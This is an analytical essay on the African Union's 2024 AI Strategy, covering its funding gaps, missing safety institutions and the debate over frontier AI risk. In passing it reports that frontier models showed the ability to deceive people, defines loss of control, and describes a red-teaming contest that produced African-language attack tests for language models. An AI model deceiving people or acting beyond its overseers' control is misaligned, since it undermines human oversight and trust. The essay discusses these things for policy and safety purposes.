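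Independence matters most when the government itself is misusing AI. During Kenya's protests against a tax bill in June 2024, networks of accounts promoted pro-government hashtags with AI-generated pictures of demonstrators waving Russian flags, and the government ordered an internet shutdown. Tombe and Kilungu treat the images as part of the state's use of AI. A task force that answers to the same government would be badly placed to investigate. Tombe and Kilungu suggest that states short of money could give an existing institution the necessary independence and powers, which seems more realistic for most countries than founding a dedicated AI regulator.

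### The Africa Declaration and the fund

In April 2025 African governments adopted the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence at the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali. The Declaration proposed a scientific panel on AI and announced an African AI fund. The Rwandan government and the World Economic Forum convened the summit. The AU took part, and Mataboge gave a speech, but the summit was not a session of an AU organ, so adopting the Declaration did not make the panel or the fund an AU body.

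Morocco's foreign minister, Nasser Bourita, draws the connection to the AU more tightly. Aldar, a Moroccan news site, reports that he presented the Declaration and its fund as progress on the recommendations of a Peace and Security Council meeting that Morocco had chaired on 20 March 2025. The council itself has been less explicit. Its communiqué of April 2026 acknowledges the Strategy, the Addis Ababa dialogue and a start-up conference in Algiers, but omits the Declaration and any African scientific panel. (The United Nations has a separate scientific panel on AI, and eight of its 40 members are African.)

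In the same communiqué, a year after the Declaration announced a fund, the AU's own security organ asks the Commission to "expedite the establishment of an African Fund for AI". This would be an AU fund that pays for infrastructure and start-ups, with special support for firms led by young people. The previous September, South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, had referred to an "AI for Africa Fund" that was still under exploration. It is unclear whether these two names and the regional fund that the Strategy proposed in 2024 all refer to one project.

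### Who is supposed to pay?

The Strategy says AI in Africa should "primarily rely on" investment by African governments and companies, so that the continent controls its own capabilities, but acknowledges that finance from the African private sector "remains insignificant". It has no budget. It promises that the AU and its members will invest and will work with "all partners" to raise money, and its planned actions include seeking financial help from foreign governments, international institutions and global companies.

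These aims could be compatible if African money came first and partners added to it. But in statements made since the Strategy, neither the AU nor any partner has publicly committed a sum to carrying it out. In Kigali, Mataboge said at the summit that the AU had asked partners for technical and financial support for its digital frameworks, but she gave no amount. She cited about US$550 million of investment in AI for African healthcare between 2020 and 2023, before the Strategy existed. In Addis Ababa a month later, she named the funding gap as one of four critical obstacles, alongside infrastructure, skills and data. The Peace and Security Council's request for a fund in 2026 also included no figure.

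The AU's own budget is unlikely to fill the gap. The African Union's *Decisions* (2026) records a February ruling by the Executive Council that decisions with financial implications must be phased in and depend strictly on available money. At the same session, the Council approved about US$14 million in additional 2025 spending for AU bodies, of which outside partners supplied US$6 million. A single data centre could cost more than the whole amount. In July, the AU reported that Angola, Ethiopia and Kenya had joined its top tier of contributors, which helps its general finances but may do nothing for AI.

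On 17 February 2026, Mataboge signed a memorandum of understanding with Google for the Commission, which both sides describe as anchored in the Strategy, according to CIO Africa's *AUC Signs Partnership With Google To Advance Africa's AI & Digital Capacity*. A memorandum of this kind normally records an intention to cooperate and does not oblige either side to pay. Two months later, the Peace and Security Council called for policies that would keep data on the continent and promote technology transfer and the disclosure of source code. Large AI companies rarely agree to disclose their source code, and the AU would be in a stronger position to insist if it had its own money.

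### Is the Strategy too weak to work?

*Artificial Intelligence, Data Sovereignty and the African Union* (2026), an essay by Hermela Brook in Horn Review, argues that the problem goes deeper than a slow start because the AU lacks the institutions to turn political leadership on AI into enforceable policy. Brook wants continental standards that the AU can monitor, compulsory reports from member states and a way to settle disputes. Her main comparison is with the African Continental Free Trade Area. Governments signed its rules before there were payment systems, common procedures and regulators to make them work. She argues that adopting a framework before the institutions can carry it out does not make them able to do so over time.

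The comparison with the free trade area is harsh, but it understates one difficulty, which is that the Strategy is not binding, while the free trade area rests on a treaty. It is also misleading in one respect, because trade needs at least two countries to act, so one unprepared customs service can hold up its neighbours. Kenya, by contrast, can lay fibre and pass an AI law on its own. The comparison works much better for shared data and common standards, where a country gains little by acting alone.

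Brook also claims that the AU has a poor record of carrying out its own summit decisions. The Executive Council's papers contain an example. In July 2024, at the session that adopted the Strategy, the Council asked for a feasibility study on letting members pay part of their contributions in national currencies. It repeated the request in February and July 2025. By February 2026 it had received neither a study nor a progress report, and it told the Commission to finish the work urgently. The AU's failure to complete one study of its own finances after three formal decisions suggests that a voluntary strategy with fifteen action areas will need closer supervision than the AU has shown so far.

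Others see a lack of coordination or capacity as the main weakness. South Centre recommends common standards in line with continental goals, better regulatory readiness and joint policymaking, all of which the Strategy had called for a year earlier. The Bennett School (2025) at Cambridge quotes the AU's admission that three quarters of young Africans lack digital skills, and warns that a young population may never become an advantage in technology without sustained spending on education and connectivity. Enforcement would not fix a lack of capacity, because a government that cannot staff a data protection office will not comply with a stricter AI framework just because the AU monitors it. Brook's remedies would therefore help states such as Kenya and Nigeria most, and the 23 about which so little is known least.

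The lack of a continental AI law in 2026 is weak evidence that the Strategy has failed. Defenders can reasonably answer the complaint that strategies do not become laws by pointing to the European Union, which took six years to get from its first AI strategy to its AI Act. Two and a half years in, about where the AU is now, the European Commission had not yet formally proposed an AI law. Six years from July 2024 would take the AU to July 2030, which is within the Strategy's own timetable.

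The EU is a fair comparison for timing but not for legal powers. When the European Parliament and the EU's governments adopt a regulation, it applies directly in every member state, and courts can enforce it. The AU has no legislature with that power, so it could not pass an AI Act even if it took six years, as the EU did. Its nearest equivalent to a regulation is a treaty, like the Malabo Convention, that each state must ratify. The EU could also rely on regulators and courts that already existed in every member state.

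The African Union may not need a binding AI law for the whole continent. In the allAfrica article, Yilma and Mutung'u reject copying the European model. Under the AU's plan for model legislation, national parliaments would pass the laws, so Kenya or Ethiopia could bind companies and ministries within its borders without waiting for the other 54 members.

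## How does the Strategy deal with the dangers of AI, including the most capable systems?

The Strategy covers everyday dangers of AI, such as biased software and disinformation, in some detail. It has very little on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time: one phrase about existential risk, a proposed ethics board and a promise of research on long-term risks. The AU has since set up an expert group on AI and security, but there is no public sign of the ethics board or the annual safety conference that the Strategy promised. People disagree about how much these gaps matter, because most African governments have few AI specialists and more immediate problems for them to work on.

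### Four groups of risk

The African Union sorts the risks of AI into four groups:

- environmental risks, such as data centres that use fresh water for cooling in regions already short of it;
- system-level risks, such as software that learns from biased data and deepens discrimination;
- structural risks, such as automation that destroys jobs and widens the gap between rich and poor;
- risks to African values, such as AI systems that appropriate indigenous knowledge and misrepresent it.

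The Strategy's list of risks is strongest on harms that AI can do while working as its makers intended, such as clerks losing their jobs to software. It gives much less attention to accidents. The system-level group, where one might expect to find them, contains only bias and privacy.

The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, a scientific review published after the Strategy was written, sorts AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) applies these categories to Africa. Most of the risks on the AU's list would fall under wider effects on society.

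### Safety as security

The Strategy defines AI systems as safe and secure when "non-authorised and maleficent actors" cannot get into them, no data leaks, and staff quickly find and contain any breach. Segun and colleagues would call this AI security. They use "AI safety" to mean preventing any unintended harm, from technical failures to large social effects. A medical chatbot could meet the AU's definition and still recommend a fatal dose, because the definition covers only breaches and data leaks.

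The rest of the safety section goes beyond this definition. It lists three kinds of threat from generative AI:

- threats in the digital sphere, including cyberattacks, fraud, impersonation and images of child sexual abuse;
- threats to political systems, as synthetic media erode trust in government;
- physical threats, as companies and armies build generative AI into infrastructure and military systems.

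This list draws on a British government paper, an annex to a longer one on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The annex looked ahead only to 2025, the year the Strategy's programme began.

The section also warns about war. If an AI system wrongly predicts an attack, a government may put its forces on alert. Its neighbour may then do the same, which would seem to confirm the prediction. This is the Strategy's clearest case of serious harm from a system's own mistake, but the Strategy proposes only research, training, an expert group and a larger African role in global talks. It proposes no limit on what military AI may decide.

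The AU's Peace and Security Council went further in April 2026, when it called for rules in line with "meaningful human control", according to the African Union. In the same communiqué, it asked the AU Commission to add AI tools, including "predictive analytics", to the AU's early warning system for conflicts. A forecast for mediators is less dangerous than one sent directly to an army, but a false alarm could still damage relations between neighbouring countries. The council accompanied the request with only a general reminder about ethics and limited capacity.

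In *From Optimism to AI Realism*, Dersso and Habu (2026) see that meeting as the start of a more realistic approach to AI. They want the council to look harder at autonomous weapons, drone warfare and software that selects targets.

### What the Strategy contains on frontier AI

The words "frontier AI" appear in the Strategy only in a web address, in the footnote citing the British paper. The Strategy mentions existential risk once, in a passage on diplomacy that asks the AU Commission to lead Africa's part in global debates on AI governance and "future planetary and existential risks of AI". It doesn't specify these risks or require any ministry or regulator to act on them.

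The Strategy's closest proposal to a control on frontier AI is an independent regional AI Ethics Board. It would review applications from research groups before they develop "novel, large-scale AI systems" that could significantly affect African societies. But the Strategy does not define "large-scale" or give the board power to refuse an application. The companies that train the largest models also have no reason to apply, so the board might never review the imported chatbots that students at African universities use.

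The Strategy also calls for African-led research on short-, medium- and long-term risks, supported by fellowships and research chairs. The research has no budget or deadline, and the Strategy does not specify what should happen if researchers find a serious danger.

Three things that now feature in most discussions of frontier AI are missing:

- Capability tests measure what a model can do, for example whether it can help someone build a biological weapon.
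- Thresholds are levels of ability or potential harm at which a developer must take precautions.
- Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it.

The Strategy recommends impact assessments, checks on AI products before schools adopt them, and incentives for red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults. None of these measures is aimed at dangerous abilities, though a red team might find some. The Strategy mentions human control only in its summary of the human rights commission's Resolution 473.

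The Strategy's date doesn't excuse these gaps. Britain had already hosted the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, and several governments had set up institutes to test advanced models. In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, leading developers promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. The Strategy names a dozen forums where governments discuss AI, but neither summit is among them.

At least one minister involved raised the alignment problem, the problem of making AI pursue what people intend. In *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), the African Union's press release from the June meeting, Lesotho's minister Nthati Moorosi asks that "the unique needs and contexts of Africa are considered" when the world addresses the problem. The Strategy, which the Executive Council adopted five weeks later, does not discuss it. The Strategy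 uses "AI Alignment" in the title of the table that matches AI to Agenda 2063, and its definition of AI assumes that systems work towards "objectives identified by humans".

The 2024 Strategy deals mainly with the dangers of biased data, deepfakes and intruders. By late 2026, however, the strongest models worked as agents, alone or in teams, and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, reports that scientists at the UN dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 warned that frontier models had shown the ability to deceive people.

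### Which of the safety bodies exist?

Only the expert group on peace and security clearly exists. It has nine members, according to TheCable's *Samson Itodo appointed to AU advisory group on AI*, and its chair is Itodo, who runs the civic organisation Yiaga Africa. According to the African Union's *AU Advisory Group on AI*, the group has a four-year term and is asked to report every six months. Its subjects include elections, cybersecurity, misinformation and the ethics of military AI. The published summary of its mandate doesn't mention testing frontier models.

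The group's work has been slow to appear. In April 2026, 22 months after the Peace and Security Council asked for a study of AI's role in governance and conflict, the study was still unfinished, though the council noted progress on a policy brief.

The AU does not appear to have created the Ethics Board or held the first annual conference on AI safety and security. The April communiqué mentions neither. In August 2025, Segun and colleagues were still recommending an annual AU forum on the subject, and cited the Strategy's promise to support the idea. The conference should have been the easiest of the three to deliver, since it needed a venue and participants, and the AU has held other large meetings on AI since 2024.

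### Two attempts to measure attention to safety

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten governments and the AU issued between 2023 and 2026, and strategies or policy frameworks from 13 countries and the AU. They coded the documents by hand for tone, emphasis on development and attention to safety, and also rated the strategies for institutional detail.

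All 13 national documents scored high on development. Six scored low on safety, and only Nigeria's and Morocco's scored high. The AU's Strategy and its public statements both scored high on development and medium-high on safety.

A medium-high score indicates that safety is fairly prominent in the text, but not which dangers it covers. Iluobe and Selvan distinguish near-term risks, such as disinformation, from long-term "structural" ones, by which they mean the concentration of power in a few companies or states, weaker democratic oversight, and advanced systems whose goals conflict with human welfare. The AU uses "structural" differently, for jobs, gender, unequal access and intellectual property. Iluobe and Selvan find that the long-term risks they describe are peripheral in AU policy.

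The Strategy's text supports that finding. But the AU does worry that foreign AI could undermine national sovereignty and that a few companies hold most of the data on Africans, so it goes too far to conclude, as the paper does, that existing strategies seem to give structural risks no attention at all.

The study has limits, most of which Iluobe and Selvan acknowledge. Official statements show what governments choose to emphasise, which may differ from what they do, and governments tend to promise more in their strategies than they can deliver. The sample includes only statements in which AI was the main subject, and some documents were left out because of language problems. The ratings are coarse, with 13 of the 14 strategies getting the same mark for institutional detail. Iluobe and Selvan do not report whether independent readers would have given the same scores.

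Segun and colleagues used the Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey of 138 countries. Its researchers looked for evidence of work on "safety, accuracy and reliability" in each country's government frameworks, government actions and the activities of non-state groups. They found such evidence in 11 of the 41 African states assessed, or 26.8%. Only Kenya had evidence of all three kinds.

The researchers collected these data between November 2021 and November 2023, before the Strategy existed, so the figure is a baseline and can't show whether the Strategy has worked. The baseline is also generous, because work by a non-state group was enough for a country to count, and the evidence for Kenya includes a digital plan that only called for a future AI strategy to ensure safety.

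Segun and colleagues welcome the Strategy but think it puts too little emphasis on technical safety measures. They cite "Concrete Safety Proposals or High-tech Hype?", a September 2024 critique by Grace Chege of the ILINA Program, an AI safety research group. Their example is disinformation, which is among the risks the Strategy takes most seriously. They say the AU recognises the danger but doesn't propose robust systems to detect disinformation.

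The paper's main proposal is an African AI Safety Institute. It would test locally developed models, study risks in the region and seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. The annual AU forum would run for at least ten years, publish a yearly report and negotiate jointly with global technology companies. Rachel Adams, one of the paper's authors, is also named in the Strategy's acknowledgements, so one of the people calling for stronger measures contributed to the Strategy.

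### Safety tests for African settings

Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, argue that safety tests designed in Western settings can miss ways in which frontier AI could cause severe harm in Africa. They treat risk as a combination of a hazard, the people exposed to it and how vulnerable those people are. For example, an AI fault that would cause only a short power cut in a rich country might kill many people in a place where hospitals and water pumps share one weak grid and have no backup.

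Ireri and colleagues count harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs 5% of a country's GDP. OpenAI's safety framework uses the same threshold for deaths and injuries, but its financial threshold is hundreds of billions of dollars. The Strategy gives African GDP as US$3.4 trillion, which averages about US$62 billion per AU member. An AI disaster could therefore cost an average African country a full year's output without reaching OpenAI's financial threshold.

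They conclude that alignment failures in Africa are unlikely to be unique to the continent. Models used there face conditions unlike those in their training, which are more likely to expose failures that could happen anywhere. This gives developers a selfish reason to grant Moorosi's request, since tests in African conditions could reveal faults that matter to all their users.

Ireri and colleagues propose a framework but have not measured how much existing tests miss. Some testing is already practical, though. The *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, from the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, describes a GSMA-supported contest in which 320 people submitted more than 42,000 attacks on language models. The organisers turned these into 4,216 verified tests in African languages and mixed-language prompts. The contest closely resembles the red-teaming that the Strategy recommends.

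### Should frontier risk be a priority for Africa?

Many African leaders would give the risks from the most capable AI systems a low priority. Iluobe and Selvan quote Abiy Ahmed, the AU's champion for AI, as saying "Our slumber worries me more than AI". They also quote the businessman Tony Elumelu, who thinks Africa should not even talk about AI while it lacks electricity. If a government has only a handful of AI specialists, work on a hypothetical catastrophe takes them away from hospitals, schools or AI systems that are already hurting people.

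Orembo, who works at Research ICT Africa and helps to draft Kenya's AI policy, argues more carefully for putting present harms first. She accepts that concerns about frontier models are legitimate, but argues that a model can pass every frontier safety test and still do damage once a bank or ministry starts using it. Her examples include welfare systems that allow no appeal and credit scores that shut informal workers out of finance. She also cites the UN's scientific panel on AI, which found that machines have mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides. People are already exposed to such failures, and a local regulator could address many of them.

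African states also have little control over frontier models. Iluobe and Selvan cite a figure that puts the continent's share of global production of machine learning and large language models below 0.5%. A safety threshold in Malawian law would not stop a company in California from training a model. Orembo points out that even governments with safety institutes often depend on voluntary arrangements with companies for access. If a British institute finds that a model can help build a weapon, Malawi can use the warning too, so it gains little by paying to repeat the test.

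Iluobe and Selvan reply that countries should not wait until they are richer to work on safety, because disinformation, surveillance and job losses have already arrived. This is a good argument for safety work in general but a weak one for work on frontier risk, since the other side wants to tackle these same harms first.

A better reply is that a country can be harmed by a model it did not build. Criminals could use a frontier model against a bank in Accra as easily as one in Frankfurt, and Segun and colleagues note that AI coding tools can already find weaknesses in poorly protected government websites. Ireri and colleagues also give a reason not to rely entirely on British or American tests. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon should give much the same result anywhere, but a test of how an AI system affects a power grid may not.

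Meanwhile, other countries are writing the rules. Kenya is the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes. According to Orembo, a Pakistani delegate at the Geneva dialogue complained that a small group of countries and companies writes the safety standards. Iluobe and Selvan warn that standards and infrastructure are hard to change once in place. Tombe and Kilungu argue that global governance won't be enough without stronger regional and national responses.

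African governments have some control as customers. The Strategy calls for standards on public purchases of AI, and these could require sellers to show how a model performs in local languages and conditions. Sellers might ignore a single small ministry, so Segun and colleagues want African states to negotiate together.

The argument for focusing on present harms is a convincing reason to give them most of the staff and money, but a weak justification for what the Strategy leaves out. Adding a sentence that required human control over high-risk systems would have taken no data centre or engineers, and the AU's own human rights commission had asked for such control three years earlier.

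The two sides agree more about institutions than about priorities. Orembo also wants a regional safety institute, working through the AU, because she doubts that every African country could build its own. Even one would be hard to staff. According to *The AI Safety Conversation Is Missing 1.4 Billion People*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the people doing AI safety work in Africa "can be counted on two hands". That is probably an undercount, since Segun's paper alone has 25 authors, but the field is small enough that three of them also worked on the paper by Ireri and colleagues. An institute that began with medical translation and election deepfakes could train the people it would later need to test frontier models.
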